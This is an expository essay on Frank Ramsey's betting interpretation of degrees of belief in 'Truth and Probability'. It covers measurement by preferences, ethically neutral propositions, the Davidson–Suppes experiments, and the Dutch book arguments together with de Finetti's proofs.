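# Ramsey's betting interpretation of degrees of belief in "Truth and Probability"

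## Why Ramsey measured belief by what people would do

Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* (1926) is about partial belief, which means thinking something likely without being sure of it. Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who also worked in philosophy and economics, proposed to measure how strongly a person believes something by the choices they would make, particularly the gambles they would accept. He argued that degrees of belief measured this way must obey the laws of probability to be consistent, and that a cunning bettor could take money for certain from anyone who broke those laws, using a set of bets that philosophers now call a Dutch book. People who treat probability as a person's degree of confidence count the essay among their founding texts, along with the work of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who reached similar conclusions independently.

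Ramsey died in January 1930, at twenty-six, without publishing the essay. His friend Richard Braithwaite included it in a posthumous collection in 1931, without a chapter on probability in science that Ramsey had planned but not written. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), the essay got little discussion until after the American statistician Leonard Savage published *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. Zappia (2026) traces this neglect in *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory*. Bertrand Russell praised the collection but thought the probability essay weaker than the work on logic. When de Finetti finally cited Ramsey, in 1952, he spelled the name "Ramsay", probably copying someone else's mistake. Savage had worked out how to combine probability and utility in one theory before he read Ramsey, and later told de Finetti in a letter that Ramsey had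 done it first.

### What "two-thirds" could mean

We understand people when they say they are fairly sure of one thing and doubtful of another, but the laws of probability apply to numbers. If someone believes to degree two-thirds that it will rain, what fact about that person makes the degree two-thirds and not three-fifths? Ramsey thought this question was important because if "believes to degree two-thirds" has no meaning, then a theory on which people should hold such beliefs has no meaning either.

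Ramsey needed to measure degrees of belief with numbers that could be meaningfully added, which a ranking from weaker to stronger would not provide. Mohs's scale of hardness, for example, gives diamond a 10 and the next hardest mineral a 9, but only the order of these numbers is meaningful. Adding lengths has a physical meaning because two rods can be laid end to end, and Ramsey needed a comparable procedure for belief.

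A *credence* is a degree of belief (Ramsey's own phrase) given as a number from 0 to 1, so someone who thinks rain exactly as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. *Odds* are the terms of a bet. Someone who bets on rain at 3 to 1 on risks £3 to win £1. According to Armendt (2003), in *Frank Plumpton Ramsey*, if the worst bet a person will accept on a proposition risks *a* to win *b*, their credence in it is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If 3 to 1 on is the worst bet they will accept on rain, their credence in rain is 3/4. The same bet can take the form of a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. Someone equally willing to buy or sell that ticket for 75p has a *betting price* of 0.75.

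*Utility* is a number that measures how much a person wants an outcome, for whatever reason. A walker might give 10 to getting home dry with empty hands, 8 to getting home dry after carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting soaked. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the person's credence that it will happen. If the walker's credence in rain is 0.3, leaving the umbrella behind has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it gives a utility of 8 in any weather, so the walker takes it.

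### Frequencies and logical relations

Ramsey began with the two accounts of probability his readers knew. One was the frequency theory, on which a probability is a proportion: the probability of recovering from smallpox is three-quarters if three-quarters of smallpox patients recover. Ramsey agreed that people often use the word this way, and that proportions give the simplest interpretation of the mathematics. For the sake of argument he even granted that the theory was right for modern physics, though he said he did not believe it. But a doctor's confidence that a particular patient will recover is a state of the doctor. Ramsey took the logic of such states to be a separate subject, and he suspected that statisticians and logicians meant different things by "probability".

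The other account came from the economist John Maynard Keynes, and it carried more weight with philosophers. In his review, *J. M. Keynes, A Treatise on Probability* (1922), the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad substantially agreed with Keynes's book. In its opening chapter, *The Meaning of Probability* (1921), Keynes argued that evidence supports a conclusion to some degree in the way that the premises of a syllogism support theirs completely. Darwin's evidence supports natural selection in this way, whatever anyone thinks of it. A proposition is probable only relative to some body of knowledge, just as a place is distant only relative to another place. But once that knowledge is fixed, the degree of belief it justifies is fixed too, and is not, in Keynes's phrase, "subject to human caprice".

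Ramsey answered that he did not perceive any such relations. He suspected that other people did not either, since they agreed so little about which one held between any two given propositions. Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, observes that this argument is psychological. Ramsey's report of what he could perceive should not, on its own, trouble a convinced Keynesian much, since a person can fail to see a logical relation that exists, as some people do when they cannot follow a proof.

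The stronger part of the criticism is that people do not agree on probabilities between the simplest propositions, where a logical relation should be easiest to see. Nobody claims to know what probability relates "This is red" to "That is blue". Everybody agrees that a coin has a probability of one-half of landing heads, yet nobody can say exactly what evidence that probability is relative to. Ramsey compared this to a world in which everyone knew the laws of geometry but no one could tell whether a given object was round or square. When he tried to estimate the probability relating two propositions, he imagined that one was all he knew and guessed how confident he would then be of the other, rather than inspecting them for a logical relation.

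Zappia recounts that Keynes, in his review of Ramsey's posthumous collection, accepted that the calculus of probabilities is a set of rules for keeping a person's degrees of belief consistent, and wrote "So far I yield to Ramsey". But Keynes still wanted to know what makes one consistent set of opinions more reasonable than another, and he thought Ramsey's answer, that some habits of inference work better than others, was inadequate.

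Even if Keynes had been completely right, Ramsey's own problem would have remained. Someone who somehow sees that the evidence supports a conclusion to degree two-thirds, and wants to believe it to just that degree, still has to know what believing it to that degree consists in.

### Strength of feeling and readiness to act

Ramsey proposed that the degree of a belief is a causal property of it, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". He thought it was observably false that stronger beliefs come with stronger feelings of conviction. The beliefs people hold most firmly often come with practically no feeling, because nobody feels strongly about what they take for granted. A person crossing a room, for example, feels no surge of confidence that the floor will hold.

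Russell had rejected a similar idea in *The Analysis of Mind* because people believe many things that never lead them to do anything. Ramsey replied that what matters is how a belief would lead someone to act in suitable circumstances, just as arsenic is poisonous even if nobody ever eats it. A person may go a year without thinking about their belief that the earth is round, but it would still guide them whenever it mattered.

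Russell's harder objection was that beliefs cannot differ from other ideas only in their effects, since two otherwise identical states would have identical effects. Ramsey conceded that there must be some inner difference, but he saw no need to know what it was before measuring its effects. He compared belief to electric current. Physicists had found that a wire joining plates of zinc and copper in acid deflected a nearby magnetic needle. They said that the wire carried a larger or smaller current according to how far the needle moved, though they could only guess at the nature of the current. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it plausible that Ramsey meant to identify partial beliefs with patterns of behaviour or with dispositions to behave. The comparison with current fits dispositions better, since it leaves room for something inside the person that causes the behaviour.

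Ramsey doubted that people know how strongly they believe something by inspecting a feeling. In many cases, he thought, a judgement about the strength of one's belief is really a judgement about how one would act in imagined circumstances. He did not claim to have proved this, but he argued that even if people could measure their beliefs by introspection, the resulting scale would have no simple connection with the theory of probability, whereas a willingness to risk £2 to win £1 has an obvious one. The natural unit for a feeling is the smallest difference a person can notice, and there is no reason to expect the step from 0.5 to 0.6 to contain as many of these units as the step from 0.8 to 0.9.

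To get from actions to numbers, Ramsey needed a theory of how beliefs and desires produce action. He chose one that he said was universally discarded, which holds that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. He considered it close enough to the truth for deliberate, businesslike conduct, and compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which remains useful although physicists know it to be false. What people want may be their own pleasure, other people's, or anything else. When they are unsure whether an outcome will occur, they multiply its value by a fraction in deciding what to do, and Ramsey defined this fraction as their degree of belief. His definition therefore assumes that people maximise expected utility.

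Zappia notes that the philosopher Ernest Nagel objected to this approach in 1939, complaining of "a dubious psychological theory". Ramsey himself wrote in a 1929 note that the essay's defect was to have treated partial belief as something for a psychologist to define and measure. Russell took that as a recantation, but the note is so compressed that it is hard to be sure what Ramsey was taking back.

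### The crossroads

Ramsey illustrated the method with a traveller who comes to a crossroads without knowing the way. The traveller rather thinks that one of the two roads is right, sets off along it, and then sees someone half a mile away across the fields who could give directions. Whether it is worth walking over to ask depends on how tiresome the walk is, how bad it would be to end up in the wrong place, and how confident the traveller is of being on the right road. The more confident the traveller is, the shorter the detour worth making, so the longest detour the traveller would accept can serve as a measure of confidence.

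Let *r* be the value of arriving at the right place, *w* the value of arriving at the wrong one, *p* the traveller's credence that the present road is right, and *f*(*d*) the cost of a detour of length *d*. Carrying on without asking has the expected utility

*pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*.

Asking guarantees the right road but costs the detour, so its value is

*r* − *f*(*d*).

For short detours asking is better, for long ones carrying on is better, and at the longest detour worth making the two are equal:

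*r* − *f*(*d*) = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*.

Subtracting both sides from *r* leaves *f*(*d*) = (1 − *p*)(*r* − *w*). The left side is what the detour costs, and the right side is the loss from ending up in the wrong place, weighted by the credence that this is where the road leads. Dividing by *r* − *w* and rearranging gives

*p* = 1 − *f*(*d*)/(*r* − *w*).

Suppose the right destination is worth 100 to the traveller and the wrong one 20, and that the longest detour the traveller would make to ask the way would reduce that value by 8. Then *p* = 1 − 8/80 = 0.9. At this value of *p*, carrying on is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92, the same as asking, which is worth 100 − 8 = 92.

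Ramsey also explained degrees of belief through imagined repetitions. A traveller with a credence of 0.9 that a road is right acts in the way that would be best if the same choice came up ten times and the road were right in nine of them. The repetitions only describe how the traveller weighs the options. The credence is not itself a frequency, since the traveller may face this crossroads only once.

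The distance alone is a poor measure of belief. If the gap between the two destinations were 160 instead of 80, a traveller exactly as confident as before would accept a detour with a disadvantage of 16. Armendt points out that this assumes the strength of a belief stays the same when the stakes change. Someone who thinks a storm fairly unlikely may leave the umbrella at home and still refuse to take out a small sailing boat. In Ramsey's theory, the belief about the storm is the same in both cases, and the behaviour differs because drowning is much worse than getting wet.

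### What is wrong with betting for money

The choice at the crossroads is like a bet, although no one has offered odds. Ramsey thought much of life was like this, and remarked that whenever people go to the station they are betting that a train will run. Using actual bets to measure belief was an older method, in which one offers a person a bet and finds the lowest odds they will take. The French mathematician Émile Borel had suggested something similar in a 1924 review of Keynes's book, though Zappia finds it unclear whether Ramsey knew of it. Ramsey called the betting method "fundamentally sound", but said it was not general enough and was bound to be inexact.

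One reason betting prices can misrepresent credences is that an extra pound is worth less to people the more pounds they have. For example, suppose someone owns £100, their utility for money is the square root of the amount they own, and they have a credence of exactly 0.5 that a coin will land heads. They would pay at most £43.75 for a ticket that pays £100 on heads. At that price, winning would leave them with £156.25 (utility 12.5) and losing with £56.25 (utility 7.5), so their average utility would be 10, the same as if they kept their £100. If they instead sold such a ticket, they would want at least £56.25 for it. An observer who treated these prices as measures of credence would wrongly infer about 0.44 from the purchase and 0.56 from the sale.

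Also, some people enjoy the excitement of betting and others can't stand it, so a person who turns down a good bet on a horse may think little of the horse or may just dislike gambling. Ramsey compared this difficulty to separating two forces that act together. And offering a bet may change the opinion it is meant to measure. If a stranger offers generous odds against a horse, a sensible person wonders what the stranger has heard. Physicists have the same problem when they measure an electric field by putting a charge into it, since the new charge can move the charges that produce the field.

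Smaller stakes solve the problem of the declining value of money. If the ticket pays £1 instead of £100, the person in the example will buy at just under 50p and sell at just over 50p, with an error of less than a tenth of a penny either way. But Ramsey pointed out that small stakes also spoil the measurement, because people can't be bothered with trifles. Someone who carelessly pays 60p for that ticket loses 10p on average, and few people will examine their opinions closely to save 10p. People may also still enjoy gambling, or wonder why the other party wants to bet, however small the stakes.

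Ramsey preferred to keep the bet but replace money with the things people actually want or want to avoid. The declining value of extra money would then no longer matter, whatever the size of the stakes. But this method requires first assigning numbers to those wants, and in the crossroads example Ramsey had simply assumed numerical values for *r*, *w* and *f*(*d*).

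## How preferences are turned into degrees of belief

To replace money with the things people want, Ramsey had to measure how much people want them, using only what they would choose as evidence. But a choice made under uncertainty depends on both a person's degrees of belief and how much they want each outcome. Someone who leaves their umbrella at home may think rain is unlikely or may not mind getting wet, and an observer cannot tell which from the choice alone.

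The problem is worse when the proposition people bet on changes how much they want the prize. Suppose the prize is an afternoon at an outdoor swimming pool, worth 10 to someone if tomorrow is hot and 5 if it is cool, while winning nothing is worth 0. The person's credence that tomorrow will be hot is 1/2. A ticket for a swim if it is hot has an expected utility of 1/2 × 10 = 5, and a ticket for a swim if it is cool has an expected utility of 1/2 × 5 = 2.5. The person therefore values the first ticket twice as much as the second, and an observer who assumes that a swim is worth the same in any weather will wrongly infer a credence of 2/3 that tomorrow will be hot.

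In general, let *p* be the person's credence in a proposition P, and let the prize be worth *a* if P is true and *b* if it is false. The two tickets are worth *pa* and (1 − *p*)*b*, and the observer takes the ratio between them for the person's odds:

apparent odds = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *a*/*b*.

The first fraction gives the person's true odds. In the example these are 1 to 1, and multiplying by 10/5 makes them look like 2 to 1 on. An observer searching for a credence of exactly 1/2 would also go wrong, because someone indifferent between the two swimming tickets has a credence of only 1/3 in hot weather (1/3 × 10 = 2/3 × 5).

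Liking P does not by itself distort the test for a credence of 1/2. Suppose P says that the weather will be hot, and hot weather is worth an extra 20 to the person whatever they win. They can expect the same benefit from it whichever ticket they hold, so it cannot make them prefer one ticket to the other. P can distort the test if it changes how much better winning is than losing.

### The four steps

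Ramsey imagined an experimenter with "the power of the Almighty", who could offer a person any possible course of events. The person's choices between outcomes offered outright would only rank them, as the Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness, without showing how much more the person values one than another. To measure these differences, Ramsey used gambles, which give one outcome if a proposition is true and another if it is false.

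He began with an *ethically neutral* proposition, meaning one whose truth or falsity makes no difference to how much the person values any outcome. "Ethically" has no moral sense here. Let P be the proposition that a stranger's coin landed heads, let A be a week in Rome and B a week of overtime, and suppose the person prefers A to B. If they are indifferent between "A if P, B if not" and "B if P, A if not", their credence in P is 1/2. Someone who thought heads more likely than tails would rather have Rome depend on heads. MacBride, Marion and colleagues (2023), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, derive this from a formula in which an outcome's value may depend on P. When P is neutral, the formula reduces to

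*p*A + (1 − *p*)B = *p*B + (1 − *p*)A,

where the letters A and B now stand for the utilities of the outcomes. Since A and B differ, *p* must be 1/2.

The second step uses P to compare differences in utility. Suppose the person is indifferent between "W if P, Z if not" and "X if P, Y if not", where W, X, Y and Z are any four outcomes. Exchanging the first gamble for the second replaces W with X if the coin landed heads, and Z with Y if it landed tails. Because heads and tails are equally likely, the loss in one case must equal the gain in the other. In symbols, ½W + ½Z = ½X + ½Y, which rearranges to W − X = Y − Z.

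Bradley (2004) explains in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* how the experimenter can now construct a scale. The experimenter sets the utility of A at 1 and that of B at 0, then looks for an outcome C, perhaps a weekend by the sea, that is exactly as good for certain as "A if P, B if not". Its utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. The experimenter next looks for an outcome D, perhaps a week of walking in the hills, that is exactly as good for certain as "A if P, C if not". Its utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. The experimenter can keep halving the gaps and can also extend the scale. If A is halfway between B and some better outcome, that outcome has a utility of 2.

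With this scale the experimenter can measure the person's credence in any other proposition *q*, such as that the local team won yesterday. Suppose the person finds D for certain exactly as good as a gamble worth 1 if *q* is true and 0 if it is false. The expected utility of the gamble is just the person's credence in *q*, and D has a utility of 0.75, so the credence is 0.75. More generally, if an outcome S for certain is exactly as good as "G if *q*, H if not", and G and H differ in utility, then

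credence in *q* = (utility of S − utility of H)/(utility of G − utility of H).

Assigning 1 and 0 to the first two outcomes does not affect the result. If the experimenter had given A a utility of 50 and B a utility of 10, D would have had a utility of 40, and (40 − 10)/(50 − 10) is again 0.75. The proposition *q* does not have to be neutral either, because Ramsey required G to include the truth of *q* and H its falsity. A supporter of the team might value a week in Rome at more than 1 if the team won. The experimenter would then have to find an outcome worth exactly 1 with the victory included, perhaps a shorter trip.

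Measuring belief by ratios of utilities instead of sums of money corrects the error that arises because an extra pound is worth less to someone the more they own. For example, if someone's utility for money is the square root of the amount they own and their credence in rain is 0.6, then owning £36 for certain is as good to them as owning £100 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. The ratio of the utilities is 6/10, which matches their credence, while the ratio of the sums is 36/100, which would give a credence of 0.36.

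Ramsey listed eight axioms that a person's preferences must satisfy for the method to work. The first two ensure that there is a neutral proposition with a credence of 1/2, and that all such propositions give the same results. The next two make indifference and equality of differences in value behave like equality in arithmetic, so that two differences equal to a third are equal to each other. The fifth and sixth guarantee enough outcomes, including one halfway in value between any two. The last two, which Ramsey barely stated, are meant to match utilities with the real numbers and rule out outcomes infinitely better or worse than others.

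Philosophers call this kind of result a *representation theorem*, a proof that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility with some credences and utilities. Ramsey only sketched his proof, and thought a full version would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". Bradley says that the proof depends on a theory of measurement by the German mathematician Otto Hölder, and that Ramsey would have known this theory. Suppes, in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, thought it unlikely that Ramsey knew it.

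Bradley argues that the axioms are better understood as conditions for measurement than as rules of rational preference. The midpoint axiom, for example, requires a person to value infinitely many outcomes differently, but it is not irrational to fail to distinguish so many. A surveyor idealises in a similar way when treating a length as an exact number.

### Whether any proposition is neutral

All of this depends on the neutral proposition, which Ramsey needed because his test attaches the same outcome first to P being true and then to P being false. The outcome "a week in Rome" must therefore leave open how the coin landed, and the person must value the week equally whether it landed heads or tails.

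Ramsey's definition of neutrality relied on Ludwig Wittgenstein's theory of atomic propositions, which are basic propositions that are true or false independently of one another and together settle everything about a possible world. An atomic proposition is neutral for someone if two worlds that differ only in its truth are always equally good to them. Ramsey thought that other theories of propositions would probably allow an equivalent definition. In 1923 he had found a difficulty in Wittgenstein's theory, concerning the claim that a point cannot logically be both red and blue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this difficulty is connected with the requirement that basic propositions be independent, and Wittgenstein recognised in 1929 that he could not sustain his claim. Without atomic propositions, it is hard to say what it means for two worlds to differ only in how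 a coin landed, since the coin would also have reflected the light differently and left different memories.

Jordan Howard Sobel argued in 1998 that almost no proposition is ethically neutral, even on Ramsey's own definition. He said he did not care whether the number of hairs on Dan Quayle's head was even, but he would care in a world where he had bet money on it. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, answers that Ramsey's definition compares worlds that differ in one atomic proposition and are otherwise identical, including in what every bet pays. This answer seems right, but it depends on the theory of atomic propositions, which most philosophers now reject.

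Bradley instead calls P neutral if, for every other proposition Q, the person is indifferent between Q alone, Q with P true, and Q with P false. A dust storm on Mars seems to meet this definition, and Bradley thinks some propositions at least come close. But Elliott, crediting Rachael Briggs and Alan Hájek, shows that no proposition that could be either true or false comes close. Let P be that a coin lands heads, and let Q be "heads and I get $100,000, or tails and I am kicked in the shins". Q with heads means getting $100,000, and Q with tails means getting kicked, so someone who cares about neither heads nor tails in itself will still care very much which one accompanies Q. One can construct a similar Q for any other proposition that could be either true or false.

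An obvious repair is to consider only the outcomes that appear in the gambles and leave out artificial ones such as Q. Sobel went further and suggested that P need only be neutral with respect to the four outcomes being compared, but his version still used atomic propositions. Elliott objects that even with such restrictions, Ramsey gives little reason to believe that a suitable proposition exists for each person.

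Elliott's own repair is to do without neutral propositions by using different outcomes of equal value. Return to the person who likes swimming more in hot weather. Suppose they value a hot day with a swim exactly as much as a cool day with a good film, and a hot day in the office exactly as much as a cool day cleaning the oven. Offer them a choice between two gambles:

- a swim if it is hot, cleaning the oven if it is cool
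- the office if it is hot, a film if it is cool

If the better days are each worth 10 and the worse days 0, the gambles are worth 10*p* and 10(1 − *p*). Indifference between them now implies a credence of 1/2 in hot weather, even though the weather greatly affects how much this person enjoys a swim. The weather is already part of each outcome, so it cannot change the outcome's value. Elliott uses the same substitution to define equal differences, then builds the scale much as Ramsey did.

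Elliott's approach has to assume that suitable substitutes exist. For any two outcomes, there must be a proposition with a credence of 1/2 and two equally good substitutes, one in which the proposition is true and one in which it is false. This is often plausible, since an unnoticed coin toss somewhere could have gone the other way without anyone minding. Elliott concedes that some outcomes may have no such substitutes, but expects that this would leave gaps in the scale rather than ruin it, which is a much smaller problem than having no neutral propositions at all. His main theorem also gives credences between 0 and 1 that need not obey the laws of probability. He considers this an advantage because ordinary people's credences plausibly don't obey them either.

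### Experiments at Stanford

For an experiment, it is enough to have a chance event that subjects don't care about and consider as likely as not, even if it isn't perfectly neutral. The philosopher Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes used Ramsey's idea extensively in the 1950s. *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* (Davidson and Suppes, 1956) developed a version of the theory closer to the conditions of real experiments. They noted that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's well-known theory of utility used numerical probabilities without explaining how to find them from behaviour.

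In spring 1954, Davidson and Suppes ran an experiment at Stanford with the psychologist Sidney Siegel, and the three published a book on their work in 1957. In *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, they described their aim as measuring utility and subjective probability separately. They concluded that their findings supported measuring utility by experiment, though only for some individuals and in appropriate circumstances.

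A related Stanford experiment illustrates such a test. Each student received $2 of playing credit and chose between two options involving four small sums of money. One option paid either the largest or the smallest sum, and the other paid one of the two sums in between. The student then tossed a die to determine which sum the chosen option paid. The die had nonsense syllables on its faces instead of numbers, so students could not favour a lucky number. If a student is indifferent between the options and thinks the two results equally likely, then by Ramsey's second step, the gap in utility between the two largest sums must equal the gap between the two smallest.

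Suppes and Walsh, in *A Non-Linear Model for the Experimental Measurement of Utility*, then used the utilities they had measured to predict people's later choices among similar offers. Prediction is a better test than fitting a scale to choices already made, because fitting is easy if the scale is flexible enough. But the stakes in these experiments were small sums of money, and Ramsey had warned that people can't be bothered with trifles. Success is therefore only weak evidence that the method would work for outcomes people care about deeply.

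### What the method takes for granted

Ramsey had complained that offering someone a bet may change their opinion. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made the same complaint about Ramsey's own method. To make someone treat "sunshine tomorrow if the coin lands heads, snow if it lands tails" as a real option, the experimenter must persuade them that he controls the weather. Believing this would change many of their other beliefs, perhaps including those the experimenter wanted to measure.

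Bradley replies to Jeffrey that the person need only choose as if the gambles would deliver what they promise. The experimenter can ask which gamble they would prefer. As Bradley admits, the method then relies on people's judgements about their own preferences, so it no longer works "for earthworms as well as philosophers", as a method based purely on observed behaviour might. Ramsey could have accepted this, since he already thought that people often judge the strength of a belief by considering how they would act. The reply answers Jeffrey, but it leaves the method open to mistakes people make about what they would choose.

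The method also assumes that people maximise expected utility, and Ramsey did not prove that they do. He argued that dissatisfaction with the idea came mainly from measuring goods badly, particularly in money. He also pointed out that he had defined his scale of utility using expected utility for propositions with a credence of 1/2, so one could expect it to suit other credences too.

This defence is stronger than it may look, because some people's preferences would fail Ramsey's conditions. Suppose a cautious person gives the worse outcome of any even gamble a weight of 0.6 and the better outcome a weight of 0.4. They pass the test for a credence of 1/2, since swapping the two outcomes doesn't change what the gamble is worth to them. If A is worth 1 to them and B is worth 0, the outcome C that Ramsey would mark as 0.5 is worth 0.4. The outcome he would mark as 0.75 is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6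 × 0.4 = 0.64, and the one he would mark as 0.25 is worth 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. On his scale, an even gamble between these last two should be as good as C. But it is worth only 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.352 to them, so they prefer C, and the experimenter can see that the assumption is false.

Ramsey's method would not detect a consistent gap between how confident someone feels and how they choose. If someone feels 90% sure of something but always gives it a weight of 0.8 in their choices, the ratio formula will return 0.8. Ramsey would say that 0.8 is their degree of belief, since he defined degree of belief as that weight. Anyone who thinks a credence is something that normally guides choice but can differ from that weight will say that the method has measured the wrong thing.

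In *Probability and Partial Belief*, the 1929 note that Russell took as a recantation, Ramsey treated probability as a condition of consistency on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. He does not seem to have given up the theory, and Rushing (2023) argues in *Decision and Theories in Ramsey's Philosophy* that he was planning a book centred on a revised version of it.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek raised a more basic objection in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). They imagined a Zen monk who prefers no outcome to any other. Ramsey's method fails at the first step for this monk, yet he could surely still think rain more likely than snow. If so, having a credence cannot just be a matter of having certain preferences.

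One reply is that a credence is a state defined by its role, together with the person's desires, in determining choices. Elliott suggests reading Ramsey this way, with the representation theorem describing that role exactly. The monk's state would then count as a credence of 0.8 in rain because of how it would affect his choices if he wanted something. This seems the best defence of Ramsey, but it requires us to suppose that the monk could acquire desires while his beliefs stayed the same, and we cannot work out those beliefs from his present preferences. A method based on preferences can therefore help to explain what a credence is, even though it cannot measure everyone's credences.

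## Why consistent degrees of belief obey the laws of probability

Ramsey's method measures a person's credences one at a time, and the results might conflict. Someone could have a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't. Ramsey thought such a person was inconsistent, much like someone who believes both a statement and its opposite. He concluded that the laws of probability extend formal logic to partial belief.

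### The four laws

Write c(P) for a person's credence in a proposition P, and c(P | Q) for their credence in P given Q. Ramsey derived four laws for credences between 0 and 1:

1. c(P) + c(not-P) = 1
2. c(P | Q) + c(not-P | Q) = 1
3. c(P and Q) = c(P) × c(Q | P)
4. c(P and Q) + c(P and not-Q) = c(P)

The rule for adding probabilities follows from the fourth law. If R and S cannot both be true, let P be "R or S" and let Q be R. Then "P and Q" is just R, and "P and not-Q" is just S, so by the fourth law the credence in "R or S" is the sum of the credences in R and S.

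Ramsey explained credence in P given Q as roughly the odds at which someone would now bet on P, with the bet void if Q is false. He noted that people often made such bets in the eighteenth century. For example, a ticket might pay $1 if it rains and the bus is late, with the seller refunding the price if it doesn't rain. Someone whose betting price for this ticket is 40 cents has a credence of 0.4 that the bus will be late given that it rains.

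Ramsey warned that a person's credence in P given Q may differ from the credence they would have in P after learning that Q is true, because learning Q might change many of their other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Ramsey gives an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who believed that if Ronald Reagan was in the pay of the KGB, we would never find out. If Lewis had learned that Reagan was in its pay, he would no longer have believed that we would never find out. But Ramsey held that when someone simply observes that Q is true, their new credence in P should equal their old credence in P given Q.

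The first law follows from the ratio formula for credence. If S for certain is exactly as good to someone as "G if P, H if not", the formula gives c(P) = (S − H)/(G − H). The same gamble can be written "H if not-P, G if P". Applying the formula to not-P gives

c(not-P) = (S − G)/(H − G) = (G − S)/(G − H),

and the two credences add up to (G − H)/(G − H) = 1. The second law follows in the same way from bets that are void if Q is false.

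To illustrate the third law, suppose someone's credence in rain is 0.5 and their credence in a late bus given rain is 0.4. They are offered a gamble worth 1 if it rains and the bus is late, and 0 otherwise. Given their conditional credence, they value this gamble the same as one worth 0.4 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The second gamble is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to them, so the first is too, and their credence that it will rain and the bus will be late is therefore 0.2. The fourth law follows from the second and third.

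The laws of probability leave open how confident someone should be of rain in the first place. Ramsey thought that someone about to draw a ball from an urn could start with any consistent expectations about its colour, just as a logician can check an argument without judging its premises. He could therefore do without Keynes's principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. He also thought he had explained why degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, which Keynes's theory left obscure.

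### Two arguments in three sentences

Ramsey gave two reasons, close together and easy to confuse, for calling anyone who breaks these laws inconsistent. One is that the person's preferences conflict. Suppose someone has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and considers a gamble worth 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. As a bet on rain, the gamble is worth 0.6 to them. As a bet on dry weather that pays 0 if they are right and 1 if they are wrong, it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Their choice would then depend on how the gamble was described, which Ramsey called absurd.

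Ramsey said he had proved that any consistent set of degrees of belief obeys the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on this because his proof relies on the expected-utility assumption and on axioms that are not plausible conditions of consistency, such as the one requiring a neutral proposition. These doubts seem right, but the fault in the example does not depend on the axioms about which propositions and outcomes exist.

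Ramsey gives the other reason in one sentence, without proof. If someone's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, "a cunning better" could make a book against them, and they would then lose whatever happened. Someone might price two tickets at 60 cents each, one paying $1 if it rains and the other paying $1 if it doesn't. They will pay $1.20 for the pair, but exactly one ticket pays, so they lose 20 cents whether or not it rains. If they priced each ticket at 40 cents, the bettor would buy both from them for 80 cents and collect $1, so they would again lose 20 cents.

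A Dutch book can also exploit a breach of the third law. Suppose someone's betting prices are 50 cents for rain, 40 cents for a late bus given rain, and 30 cents for both together, when the law requires 20 cents. The bettor arranges three trades, with these results for the person:

| Trade | No rain | Rain, bus on time | Rain, bus late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys for 30¢ a ticket paying $1 if it rains and the bus is late | −30¢ | −30¢ | +70¢ |
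| Sells for 40¢ a ticket paying $1 if the bus is late, void if there is no rain | 0 | +40¢ | −60¢ |
| Sells for 20¢ a ticket paying 40¢ if it rains | +20¢ | −20¢ | −20¢ |
| Total | −10¢ | −10¢ | −10¢ |

### De Finetti's version

De Finetti supplied the proof that Ramsey left out, without knowing of Ramsey's work. The philosopher Donald Gillies reports in *The subjective theory* that de Finetti said he had written a complete account of his theory by April 1928. De Finetti began publishing it in 1930, a year before Ramsey's essay appeared, and published the detailed proof in 1931. He gave a fuller account in his 1935 Paris lectures, which became *La prévision* (1937).

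In de Finetti's scheme, a person names a betting price for each of several events, and an opponent then chooses the stakes and decides who buys and who sells. Because the person doesn't know whether they will be buying or selling, they do best to name the price they think is right, rather than a low one that would favor them as a buyer or a high one that would favor them as a seller. De Finetti called a set of prices *coherent* if the opponent cannot choose bets that guarantee a profit. His early papers used money, with stakes small compared to the person's wealth, whereas Ramsey used utility. Gillies prefers money because he doubts that anyone can satisfactorily compare the utility of an hour's swimming with that of an hour's reading.

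De Finetti proved that prices are coherent if and only if they obey the laws of probability. Suppose exactly one of several events must happen. If the prices add up to more than $1, the opponent sells the person one ticket on each event, and if they add up to less, the opponent buys one of each. Either way the opponent is sure to profit, so coherent prices must add up to exactly $1. Trades like those in the table prove the multiplication law.

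The converse is that no Dutch book is possible if the prices obey the laws. To prove it, we average the opponent's gains over all possible outcomes, weighting each gain by the person's credence in that outcome. A bet at the person's own price contributes nothing to this average, so the average is zero however many bets the opponent combines. It would be positive if the opponent gained in every outcome, so the opponent cannot be sure of a gain. Ramsey asserted the converse without proving it. Philosophers usually credit it to John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman, who published proofs independently in 1955, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that de Finetti's 1931 paper had already covered both directions. The converse matters because avoiding a sure loss would be no reason to obey the laws if people who obeyed them were just as exposed to one.

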